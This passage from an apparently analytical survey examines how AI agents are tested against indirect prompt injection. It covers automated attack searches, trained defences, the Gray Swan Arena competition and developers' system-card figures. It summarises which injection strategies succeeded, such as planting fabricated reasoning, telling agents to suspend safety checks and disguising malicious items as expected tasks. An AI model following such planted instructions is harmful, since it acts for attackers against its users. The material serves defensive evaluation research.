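With CaMeL, attacks succeeded at most 1.8% of the time on any model, but the defence lowered the agents' utility by 25 to 51 percentage points. DRIFT's effect on utility ranged from a small gain on Gemini 2.5 Flash to a 30-point loss on DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Progent lowered utility by 3.5 to 10.6 points, and ROPE lowered it by 7.1 points on GPT-4o-mini and 10.5 on GPT-5.4-mini.

Progent looks like a good compromise on these tasks but not on AgentDyn's, where the agent often has to work out what to do from what it reads. Progent reduced GPT-4o-mini's utility from 46.7% to 6.7% there because its rules also blocked much of the legitimate work. ROPE kept utility at 43.3% with an ASR of 2.9%, the best combination in the AgentDyn tests. Four of AutoDojo's six authors also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful. Two of those four also worked on PIGuard and DRIFT, which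 both did worse.

### How much the user leaves open

Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much of the decision the user leaves to outside content:

- **Fully specified.** The user gives the action and all its details, for example by asking the agent to change their address to one typed in the request.
- **Parameter-open.** The user gives the action, but the agent has to find some of the details. An example is paying a bill when the amount and payee are in a file.
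- **Action-open.** The user leaves the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list on a web page.

Attacks succeeded more often when users left more open. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence and attack | Action-open | Parameter-open | Fully specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, fixed note | 87.5% | 63.9% | 43.3% |
| None, AutoDojo | 79.2% | 60.5% | 32.3% |
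| PIGuard, AutoDojo | 54.2% | 31.1% | 17.3% |
| ProtectAI, AutoDojo | 45.8% | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| DataFilter, AutoDojo | 54.2% | 38.2% | 20.5% |
| Progent, AutoDojo | 8.3% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| DRIFT, AutoDojo | 4.2% | 8.0% | 3.9% |
| ROPE, AutoDojo | 8.3% | 4.6% | 3.1% |

Part of the gap exists even with no defence, but the filters also gave less protection on the action-open tasks. Compared with no defence, ProtectAI cut AutoDojo's success rate by 88% on fully specified tasks and by 42% on action-open ones. PIGuard cut it by 46% and 32%, respectively.

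Filters do worse on action-open requests because they look for text that tries to direct the agent, and in these requests the user lets outside text do that. If the user has asked the agent to carry out a to-do list, an attacker can add an item that looks like the others. The filter has nothing unusual to detect, and the agent has good reason to think the user wants the item done.

Progent and DRIFT avoid this problem by planning from the user's request. When the request is vague, they often allow only tools that read data, so the agent can't make an injected payment or one that is really on the list. AutoDojo still succeeded in 5 of 24 action-open cases against Progent on DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

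The action-open results on AgentDojo come from 24 cases based on four user tasks, so PIGuard's 54.2% is 13 successes out of 24. One of the four tasks only asks the agent to read a web page, which is an odd fit for the category. Ma and colleagues classified the tasks by hand and acknowledge that others might disagree with some of their choices. The grades are also unevenly spread across settings, since no Slack task is fully specified and no travel task is action-open.

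AgentDyn provides more evidence, with 12 action-open tasks and 114 cases. AutoDojo's ASR against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini was 26.3% for action-open tasks, 15.7% for parameter-open ones and 5.5% for fully specified ones. The pattern held in two of AgentDyn's three settings. In the third, which covers everyday errands, the undefended agent was vulnerable more than 66% of the time at every grade. The researchers suggest this is because the agent took similar steps in all of those tasks and so met similar injections.

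### Search with and without the model's weights

AutoDojo varies the defence and keeps the search method the same. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, June 2026) instead compares two search methods, GCG and TAP, on agents with no added defence. GCG is a gradient method that adjusts 30 tokens placed around the attacker's goal. TAP is a black-box search in which one language model writes several versions of an injection, another rates how well each worked, and the search develops the best ones further.

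The researchers chose five user tasks and four attacker goals in each of AgentDojo's four settings, giving 80 pairs. They ran two versions of each method. In the single-task version, they generated a separate injection for each pair. In the universal version, they searched for wording that would work when placed around any attacker goal. They trained this version on 18 pairs from three of the settings, and some of those pairs were also among the 80 test pairs. The table gives the ASR for each.

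| Target model | GCG, single-task | GCG, universal | TAP, single-task | TAP, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23.0% | 24.1% | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 | under 1% | under 1% | 4.5% | 4.7% |

TAP did much better than GCG without seeing the model's weights, so a developer can't rely on keeping the weights secret to prevent this kind of attack. TAP was also faster. A single-task search took about 0.6 hours with TAP and 1.5 hours with GCG, and a universal search took 2.4 hours with TAP and 21.9 hours with GCG. The gradients may not have helped GCG much. When the researchers replaced its gradient-guided changes with random ones in two of the settings, the attack success rate on Qwen3-4B was about 33%, compared with about 25% for the normal version.

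The GCG results for GPT-5 are low partly because the researchers had no access to its weights. They tested it with injections that GCG had found on smaller open models, so the results measure transfer, which is how well an attack developed on one model works on another.

To study transfer more closely, the researchers took 20 pairs for which GCG had found working injections on Qwen3-4B and tried those injections on seven other models. Model family affected the success rate more than model size did. The universal injections worked 47.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B, 36.0% on Qwen3-32B and 29.6% on Qwen3-235B, but only 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

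Hofer and colleagues conclude that attacks developed on small open models don't transfer to frontier models. Their experiment supports this for GCG's strings of odd tokens, but they didn't test TAP's readable text in the same way. An injection that looks like an ordinary bill might well transfer better, since it doesn't depend on how one model processes odd tokens.

GPT-5 also needed a different kind of attack than Qwen3-4B did. Fake orders from an authority often worked on Qwen3-4B on the first attempt. GPT-5 mostly ignored them and often asked the user for more details, which stopped the attack. The injections that worked on GPT-5 looked like part of an expected document or described the harmful action as a step the user's task required. AutoDojo found a similar disguise while searching for a way past PIGuard.

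The ASR also depends on the model writing the attacks. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5 as the attacker, universal TAP's ASR fell from 45.2% to 10.7% on Qwen3-4B and from 4.7% to 0.4% on GPT-5. Some attacker models refused to write injections, and a few wrote injections that warned the target not to trust them. A low ASR in an automated test may therefore mean only that the attacker was weak or unwilling, and the same agent could have a higher ASR if retested with a better attacker.

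### What a search can and cannot establish

When the reported result of a search is its best injection, that result depends on the number of attempts. Suppose ten different injections each have a true success rate of 20%, and the program tries each on ten tasks. The best of them will succeed on at least four tasks about 72% of the time by luck. Hofer and colleagues reduced this problem by running each finished injection six more times. Ma and colleagues didn't repeat their full evaluation because of the cost, and based their findings only on large differences.

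The attack success rate again depends on whether it is counted over runs or over pairs. Universal TAP succeeded in 4.7% of all runs on GPT-5, but at least one of four separate attempts succeeded on 30% of the pairs. For single-task TAP, the corresponding figures are 4.5% and about 14%.

Larger budgets usually help the attacker, though not always by much. On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, AutoDojo reached 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Ma and colleagues also gave four earlier attack methods the same number of trials as AutoDojo, which was far fewer than their designers had used. AutoDojo beat them against most of the defences. Against PIGuard, the best of the four reached 18.1%. When Ma and colleagues trained the two reinforcement-learning attackers for as long as their designers had, both improved against nearly every defence, but AutoDojo still did best against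 eight.

Giving the attacker more information about the defence doesn't always help either. When Ma and colleagues gave the attacker model PIGuard's internal scores and the reason each injection had failed, the ASR fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacker focused on getting past the filter and wrote injections that the agent was less likely to follow.

Attackers with far more resources have done much better. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that attackers who knew how a defence worked could bypass 12 published defences, in most cases more than 90% of the time. Some of their attacks used the model's weights and others relied on human experts. Ma and colleagues point out that the defences tested were prompts, filters and trained models, so the result doesn't cover system-level designs such as CaMeL. Nasr and colleagues estimated what a determined expert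 can achieve, rather than what someone with a small budget and little information can, which is what AutoDojo estimates.

Like a failed fixed attack, a failed search doesn't prove that an agent is secure. None of AutoDojo's attacks on CaMeL succeeded in 389 cases on GPT-4o-mini. If the cases were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.8% with 95% confidence, but only for injections like AutoDojo's. Some of the forged data fields that Choi and colleagues tested got past CaMeL with normal tracking.

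A search can do worse than the attacks it started from. Against undefended GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo reached 52.4%, compared with 58.6% for the fixed note, because Ma and colleagues required the search to return a new injection even when one of the originals worked better. A real attacker would use whichever attack succeeded more often, so the higher rate is the better estimate of the risk.

### Defences trained against a changing attacker

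A developer can train the defence on these attacks. Ma and colleagues expect this to make filters more resistant, but an attacker can then rerun the search against the improved filter. Two 2026 projects therefore train an attacker and a defender together, so that the defender keeps facing new attacks as it learns.

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of the open model Qwen3.5-9B as attacker and defender. The attacker could write several injections during one task, revising each in response to what the defender had done. Both sides also played against earlier versions of their opponents, so that the defender wouldn't forget how to resist old attacks. In a final stage, stronger models worked on tasks while the trained attackers tried to mislead them, and the defender learned from the runs in which the stronger models stayed safe and completed the task.

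In the main test of 1,187 attacked cases, CoER's training reduced the attack success rate from 41.3% to 0.2%. The share of tasks that the agent completed without falling for the attack rose from 39.6% to 76.2%, so the agent wasn't resisting attacks by giving up on its tasks. Most of the drop in attack success came from the final stage, since the rate was still 25.8% after the attacker and defender had trained together. That earlier stage still helped, because the same final training reduced the rate only to 6.0% when it started from the original model.

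The attacker in the main test could adapt during each run, but it had finished its own training and couldn't learn from CoER's final defender. The researchers therefore ran harder tests:

- **More attempts.** They gave four trained attackers two attempts each and counted a case as lost if any attempt worked. The ASR rose from 0.25% with one attempt to 4.97% with all eight, or from 3 cases to 59.
- **More training.** They kept the final defender fixed and trained an attacker against it. Its best ASR was 0.59% among the runs in which the agent reached an injection.
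- **An outside attacker.** They used the task-injection attacks from AgentLAB, with GPT-5.4 writing them. The ASR was 37.4% for the original model, 15.8% after joint training and 14.1% after the final stage.

The last result is the most informative because the attacker wasn't part of CoER's training. The final stage nearly eliminated successful attacks by CoER's own attackers but barely reduced those by the outside one. This suggests that the defender had partly learned to resist the style of the attackers it trained with. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers built on a different model might find weaknesses theirs missed. Still, the agent completed more AgentLAB tasks safely after the final stage, 77.1% compared with 70.4%.

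Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, designed their attacker to look for delayed attacks, in which the agent does several reasonable things before it does anything harmful. To show that delay matters, they first rewrote 48 of AgentDojo's attacks by hand, keeping the attacker's goals but moving the harmful action later in a plausible series of steps. The attack success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.3% against PIGuard and from 8.3% to 54.2% against TSGuard, a defence that checks the agent's actions step by step.

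CoDeL alternates between searching for such attacks and training the defender on those that work. The defender gets separate rewards for resisting the attack and for making progress on the user's task, so it can't score well by refusing to do anything. Over ten rounds, the attacker's success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2%. When Yang and colleagues stopped training the defender but let the attacker continue, the success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%, which shows that the attacker was improving too.

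On AgentDojo, CoDeL reduced the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, from 36.4% to 4.2%, and raised the model's utility with no attack from 63.2% to 77.9%. Training on a fixed set of attacks was enough to lower the attack success rate to 9.7%, so the changing attacker accounts only for the further drop to 4.2%.

Yang and colleagues then tested the defender, with no further training, on AutoDojo and on ASPI, a benchmark whose attacks exploit moments when an agent asks for clarification. The defender's ASR was 8.1% on AutoDojo and 12.4% on ASPI, both well above CoDeL's 4.2% on AgentDojo's standard attacks. Meta-SecAlign, the strongest of the three rival defences, had ASRs of 18.9% and 17.5%. Yang and colleagues describe both benchmarks as adapting to the defence under test. However, AutoDojo also includes a library of injections its developers optimised against other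 defences, and a defence tested only on those would have had a much easier test than one that faced a new search.

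## Public red-teaming competitions

In a public red-teaming competition, the organisers invite people to look for weaknesses in an AI system by attacking it, usually offer prizes, and record what they try. Hundreds of people will probably try more kinds of attack than an automated search with a single attacker model, which can make thousands of attempts but may keep returning to the same few ideas. However, participants choose which model to attack and when to give up, so their success rates are hard to interpret.

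### People and automated attackers

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment on the drawbacks of collecting repetitive injections. Researchers collected working injections from two automated attackers, 7,132 from PISmith and 4,282 from RL-Hammer, and trained a separate copy of the small model Qwen3-4B to resist each collection. They then tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 cases in which simple attacks had beaten the original model. The best of the three succeeded in 19 cases against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and in 11 against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

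This is a small test, but three of the four set-ups gave the same pattern. The researchers say this happens because a tool tends to reuse a trick that works. Both tools check that their injections vary, but the checks compare wording, so a tool can pass them by rephrasing the same trick.

Human attackers may try a wider range of attacks because they don't all start from the same ideas. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recommends competitions especially for models that already resist known attacks, because people keep looking for new attacks and adapt them to the target.

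People are no longer always the stronger attackers. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to write injections and ran it on a copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while people had succeeded in only a small share of them. The result is OpenAI's own, and part of the gap may come from persistence, since a program can make far more attempts than a person.

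Prizes affect which attacks people look for. For *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran a human contest on AgentDojo tasks and paid $200 for the shortest working injection in each challenge. The winning injections are therefore likely to be much shorter than a fraudster would have reason to make them. An entry counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. The automated attacks in the same study didn't have to meet that condition, so the two sets of success rates aren't directly comparable.

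Most entrants earn modest pay. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* profiles Bettridge, a security engineer who started for fun and earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges over almost a year, or less than $10 per challenge. An attacker who expects to steal thousands from a single victim has more reason to persist with a difficult target than these entrants do.

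### How the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena worked

Gray Swan, a security company, ran the Arena competition in late 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, published in March 2026, reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

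The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18 of them the agent calls tools for jobs such as managing email or a smart home, in 15 it works on code in a repository, and in 8 it operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario has a user's task, one injection point and one harmful action the attacker tries to cause. The harmful action resembles the agent's legitimate work. For example, an agent looking for urgent emails might mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses it.

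Participants read the whole conversation up to the injection point, then wrote the text to insert there. They knew which action they had to make the agent take and could see which tools it had already used, but not the tools' full definitions. The agent then had one turn, in which it could make several tool calls. Participants saw its response immediately and could revise their text as often as they liked before submitting an attempt for judging.

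Most scenarios used two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, for instance by comparing its tool calls with the target call. A language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the reply had to score above 7 on all of them. To succeed, an attack generally also had to leave no sign in the final reply of what had happened. The organisers removed the injected text from the transcript before the model judged it, which made it harder for an attack to hijack the judge. They based the pass mark on experience with earlier competitions and did not test other values on this data.

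Anthropic proposed the competition, and employees of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic are among the paper's authors, so several developers had a stake in the results. The interface limited favouritism by giving each participant a different set of random names for the models.

### Attempts, submissions and scenarios

The organisers calculate the overall attack success rate (ASR) by dividing the 8,648 successes by all 271,588 attempts, including those never submitted for judging, which gives 3.2%. Dividing by only the 67,634 submitted attempts gives 12.8%. This higher figure excludes most of the obvious failures, because participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit. The lower figure includes unsubmitted attempts as failures even if they worked.

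Neither figure measures how many kinds of task an attacker can disrupt. The table compares the most and least resistant models on the 37 scenarios left after excluding a pilot round.

| Model | ASR over all attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% of about 12,000 | 13 of 37 (35%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% of about 19,600 | 37 of 37 (100%) |

Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but participants still beat it in 13 scenarios, more than a third of the total. It faced an average of about 320 attempts per scenario. If each attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, participants would have beaten it in about 30 scenarios. Its weaknesses were probably concentrated in certain tasks, although participants also spread their attempts unevenly, which could explain part of the gap.

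Participation was uneven, which affects all the model comparisons. The 50 most active participants, about a tenth of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of the activity. Most models faced 130 to 160 different people, and the organisers found no clear link between a model's attack success rate (ASR) and how many people attacked it. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that the most skilled participants spent equal time on each model.

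Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, but this doesn't show that people kept finding new kinds of attack. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could add another success by changing a few words of a working attack. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), written by the paper's first author, presents the growth as a sign that more effort always produces more successes. Gray Swan also sells attack and monitoring software, so it has a commercial interest in this more alarming interpretation.

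### Differences between settings and models

Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on tool-use agents, 3.1% on computer-use agents and 2.5% on coding agents. The organisers suggest that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they used transcripts from real coding tools, which may resemble the models' safety training. Many of the tool-use scenarios instead used tool results generated by a language model. If that explanation is right, less realistic scenarios can make an agent look more vulnerable than it is. But the harmful actions in the coding scenarios were also different and may have been harder to bring about.

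The published 95% intervals for these three rates extend less than 0.2 percentage points either way. These intervals are too narrow, as they would have been for the Amazon benchmark, because the attempts aren't independent. A small group of people made most of the attempts, often by reworking one idea.

The mix of settings also affects the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ASR was 16.2% on computer use and 8.9% on tool use. Three other models skipped the computer-use scenarios because they could not read screenshots. Without those scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have come last, but by a much smaller margin.

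The organisers found a weak correlation (−0.31, p = 0.3) between the models' ASRs and their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions used as a measure of general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on the questions, but their ASRs were 8.5% and 4.8%. With only 13 models, however, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.55 in either direction to be statistically significant, so a moderate link could easily have gone undetected.

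Within the Claude family, the attack success rate fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. The organisers conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. That fits the data, but the organisers didn't run all the models under the same conditions. They switched off extended reasoning for most of them and left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Haiku 4.5.

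### Attacks moved to other models

After the competition, the organisers took 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and ran them on all 13 models and two others. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. These rates are much higher than those in the competition because every attack had already worked at least once. On Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models, the attacks succeeded 16% of the time, clearly less often than on its predecessor.

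How well an attack transferred to other models depended on the model it had first worked on. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, but only 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. Hofer and colleagues similarly found that automated attacks rarely transferred from small open models to leading ones.

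The organisers' explanation is that an attack can beat a well-trained model only by exploiting a more basic weakness that many models share. This is plausible, but two other explanations are possible. Attacks beat Opus 4.5 in only about a third of the scenarios, and those may have been the easiest to attack. If every model was weak there, attacks from those scenarios would transfer well whichever model they first beat. Comparing attacks that first beat different models in the same scenarios would help settle this. Participants could also perfect an attack on a weaker model before trying it on Opus 4.5, so some of the 44 may already have been known to work on other models.

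Dziemian warns that someone who breaks the most resistant model can probably break every other model. The figures support a weaker claim, because at least one model resisted more than half of the 44 attacks.

Many attacks also failed when the organisers reran them on the model where they had first succeeded. The rerun success rate was 50% or higher for the Claude and GPT models. Language models choose their output partly at random, and the organisers had scored each attack only once. An attack that works one time in five could therefore enter the collection by succeeding on its scored run, then usually fail on a rerun. Some of the recorded failures would likewise have succeeded on a second try.

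### Common strategies

The organisers used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies. Attempts succeeded most often when they planted fabricated reasoning for the agent to adopt (4.3%), told it to suspend its safety checks (4.1%), offered rewards or threatened penalties (4.0%), or imitated the formatting that separates messages (4.0%). Emotional appeals had the lowest success rate, at 1.6%.

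Most of the 27 rates fall between 3% and 4.3%, and the average attempt combined four strategies, so the ranking is weak evidence of which strategy made an attempt succeed. Fabricated reasoning may also have ranked first because most models had their own reasoning switched off.

The organisers searched the successful attacks for near-identical texts. One group of 63, all from a single participant, presented the agent's situation as a simulation and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. People evidently reuse a working trick too, and a competition's variety comes from having many participants rather than from each one's inventiveness.

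### Whether the rates are an upper bound

The organisers call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, because participants knew much more than most real attackers, who can't read the user's conversation and may have to guess which tools the agent has.

Attackers had less information in a less formal challenge described by Willison (2026). Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it leak a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. At Opus 4.5's Arena rate of 0.5%, that many attempts would have produced about 30 leaks. Having less information can't explain the whole difference, because the assistant also ran on a newer model, had explicit rules against revealing secrets, and faced only one kind of attack. Willison still advises against relying on such an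 agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

The organisers' claim covers only single-turn attacks. Arena participants could plant text in only one place and couldn't add more after seeing how the agent reacted. In Jiang and colleagues' tests against GPT-5.1, an attack that could add text over several turns in response to the agent succeeded about ten times as often as a fixed one-step attack. Such adaptive attacks could therefore succeed more often than the Arena's rates.

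Even for a single turn, "upper bound" is too strong, because the attack success rate is an average over everything participants tried, including clumsy first attempts. A skilled attacker can do better than the average, as GPT-Red did against GPT-5.1. On another Gray Swan benchmark, made up of stronger attacks, the success rate against Opus 4.5 was 4.7% with one attempt and 63% with 100 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

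The scoring also left out some harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did what the attacker wanted in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its ASR, but about half of those attempts didn't count because they failed the second judge. However, the organisers had developers switch off the filters that normally protect some of these models, which probably raised the rates. The Arena therefore gives attackers a lot of information and weak defences to overcome, but it doesn't measure the most they could achieve with those advantages.

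### Earlier competitions

In Microsoft's LLMail-Inject, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025, entrants developed indirect injections against specific defences, according to MSRC's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025). This kind of contest can show how well a particular defence resists people who keep revising their attacks. The Arena can't show this, because its organisers removed the filters to compare the models themselves.

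Gray Swan's earlier Agent Red Teaming (ART) challenge was much larger than the Arena. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month of attacks on 22 models in March and April 2025. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes across 44 harmful behaviours, and paid out $171,800. Participants could use both direct and indirect injection, and these totals include both.

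Those totals give a success rate of 3.4%, while The Decoder reports an average of 12.7%. The Arena's rates were similar, at 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of submissions. The Decoder's figure may also be a share of submissions, or it may be an average over models instead of attempts.

### Later rounds of the Arena

The organisers planned to repeat the Arena with new scenarios and newer models, because fixed attacks go out of date. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes the IPI Black Challenge, a three-week contest in which people attack agents running in the same software as commercial products. This should test a product's built-in limits and permissions as well as its model.

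Attacks from the first-quarter round now serve as a fixed benchmark for newer models. For its report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used 1,130 of these attacks from 28 new scenarios, choosing attacks that had worked on several models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, 0.5% against Opus 4.8 and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates rise when the attacker can try repeatedly.

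Opus 5's 0.2% isn't directly comparable with Opus 4.5's 0.5% in the first Arena. The 0.5% is based on every attempt against Opus 4.5, including the failed ones, whereas the 0.2% is based on proven attacks developed against other models. The 0.2% therefore measures how often those attacks transfer to Opus 5, and nobody could revise them after seeing how it responded. Gemini 3.1 Pro was at a disadvantage on this benchmark because it had taken part in the round that supplied the attacks.

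Outside researchers have far fewer attacks to work with. To avoid helping real attackers, the organisers of the first Arena published only 95, all of which had beaten a Qwen model and failed on every closed model. *CT0* (2026), which used them to test a cybersecurity model, warns that they aren't representative of the attacks a deployed agent would face. Even so, the filter in that test caught only 25 of the 95. An agent that resists all of them has passed an easy test, because only the developers and the two government institutes have the attacks that beat the strongest models.

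## Developers' tests of their own models

Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, a report on what the model can do and how it did in safety tests. Several now include prompt-injection results. These results cover newer models than most academic studies do, and developers can use attacks that outside researchers don't have. But developers choose which tests to run, which results to publish and when to replace one test with another.

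### Scores in the latest cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test in the card. Opus 5's scores, published in July, are therefore a reasonable guide to the newer model. But Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

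The table gives the main published results. Only rows from the same test are directly comparable, and a dash marks an unspecified condition.

| Test | Model | Setting | Attacks | Attempts | Extra safeguards | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | Claude Opus 5 | Tools, coding, computer use | Contest entries, fixed | 15 | – | 2.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Same | Same | 15 | – | 5.5% |
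| | Muse Spark (Meta) | Same | Same | 15 | – | 16.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | Same | 15 | – | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | GPT-6 Astra | Tools, coding, computer use | Contest entries, fixed | 15 | On | 8.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | Same | 15 | – | 27.0% |
| GPT-Red | GPT-6 Astra | Content from third parties | Written by OpenAI's attacker model | 1 | – | 0.21% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | Same | 1 | – | 3.77% |
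| Browser, Opus 4.8 card | Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | Adaptive | 1 | Off | 31.5% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Same | Same | 1 | On | 0.5% |
| Computer use, Opus 4.6 card | Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | – | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | – | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | – | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Coding, Opus 4.6 card | Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | – | 200 | Off | 0% |
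| AgentDojo | Grok 4.20 (xAI) | Simulated tools | – | – | – | 33% |

The smaller Gray Swan set comes from the Arena's first-quarter round, and the larger set adds attacks from April. Schneier (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on the smaller set in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on the larger set.

Opus 5 and Astra faced different attacks, so their rates of 2.0% and 8.5% can't be compared directly. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on both sets of attacks and did worse on the larger one, so that set may be harder. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's on the smaller set, and Astra's was just under a third of Sol's on the larger one, which tentatively favours Opus 5. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures may come from later versions of older models, so the two companies may not have tested the same version of Sol.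 OpenAI also tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled.

Both cards show that Sol was fairly vulnerable, and OpenAI reports a worse result for Sol, its own model, than Anthropic does. This makes it less likely that Anthropic picked a test that was unfair to Sol.

The browser results show that safeguards outside the model can provide much of the protection. VentureBeat reports that, with "thinking" (extended reasoning before the model acts) switched on, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without Anthropic's extra safeguards and 0.5% with them. With thinking off and safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments. The models also differ greatly in their own resistance. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against the older Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview. For a developer who builds an agent on one of these models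 without the safeguards, the higher figures are the relevant ones.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on an attack success rate of zero across 129 scenarios. Anthropic got this result with an added protection called auto mode, and the rate without it was 3.7%. If the scenarios were a random sample of browser tasks, the zero result would still be consistent with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of such tasks, at 95% confidence. Results also depend on the attacker's skill. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes an earlier Anthropic browser test in which an adaptive attacker combined several known techniques. The attack success rate was 1%, which Anthropic regarded as a meaningful risk.

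Results for one kind of task can also be a poor guide to results for another. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a constrained coding environment without extra safeguards, but when it operated a computer through a graphical interface, the first attempt worked 17.8% of the time.

Google and Meta have published less about prompt injection. VentureBeat's June comparison found no injection rate in either company's model cards, and the 16.5% figure for Meta's Muse Spark comes from Anthropic. None of the tests in the table includes Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced in September 2026.

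### Success after repeated attempts

Some of the scores in the table are for one attempt and others are for 15 or 200. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The Decoder reports the results Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the single-attempt rate would imply a success rate of 1 − 0.953^10 = 38.2% at ten attempts, which is fairly close to the reported figure, and 99.2% at 100, which is far above it.

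The formula fails because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the rest, the average for one attempt would be 0.63 × 7.5% = 4.7%, as before. After ten attempts, the attacker would have succeeded in about 54% of the vulnerable scenarios, or 34.1% of all scenarios. After 100, the attacker would have succeeded in nearly all the vulnerable scenarios, and the overall success rate could not rise above 63%.

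| Attempts | Formula with *p* = 4.7% | Reported for Opus 4.5 | Imagined mix of scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% | 63.0% |

Other mixes of difficulty would fit about as well, including one in which the hardest scenarios need thousands of attempts, so the close match doesn't prove that 37% of the scenarios were impossible to attack. But unequal difficulty always makes the result lower than the formula predicts, because later attempts are increasingly made on scenarios where earlier ones failed.

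The formula also predicts too high a rate on the smaller Gray Swan set. Sol's attack success rate was 3.1% for one attempt, so the formula predicts 37.6% after 15 attempts, but the reported rate was 20.0%. For Opus 4.8 it predicts 7.2%, compared with the reported 5.5%. The gap is larger for Opus 4.6's computer-use result. At 17.8% per attempt, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost always succeed, but in about a fifth of cases every attempt failed.

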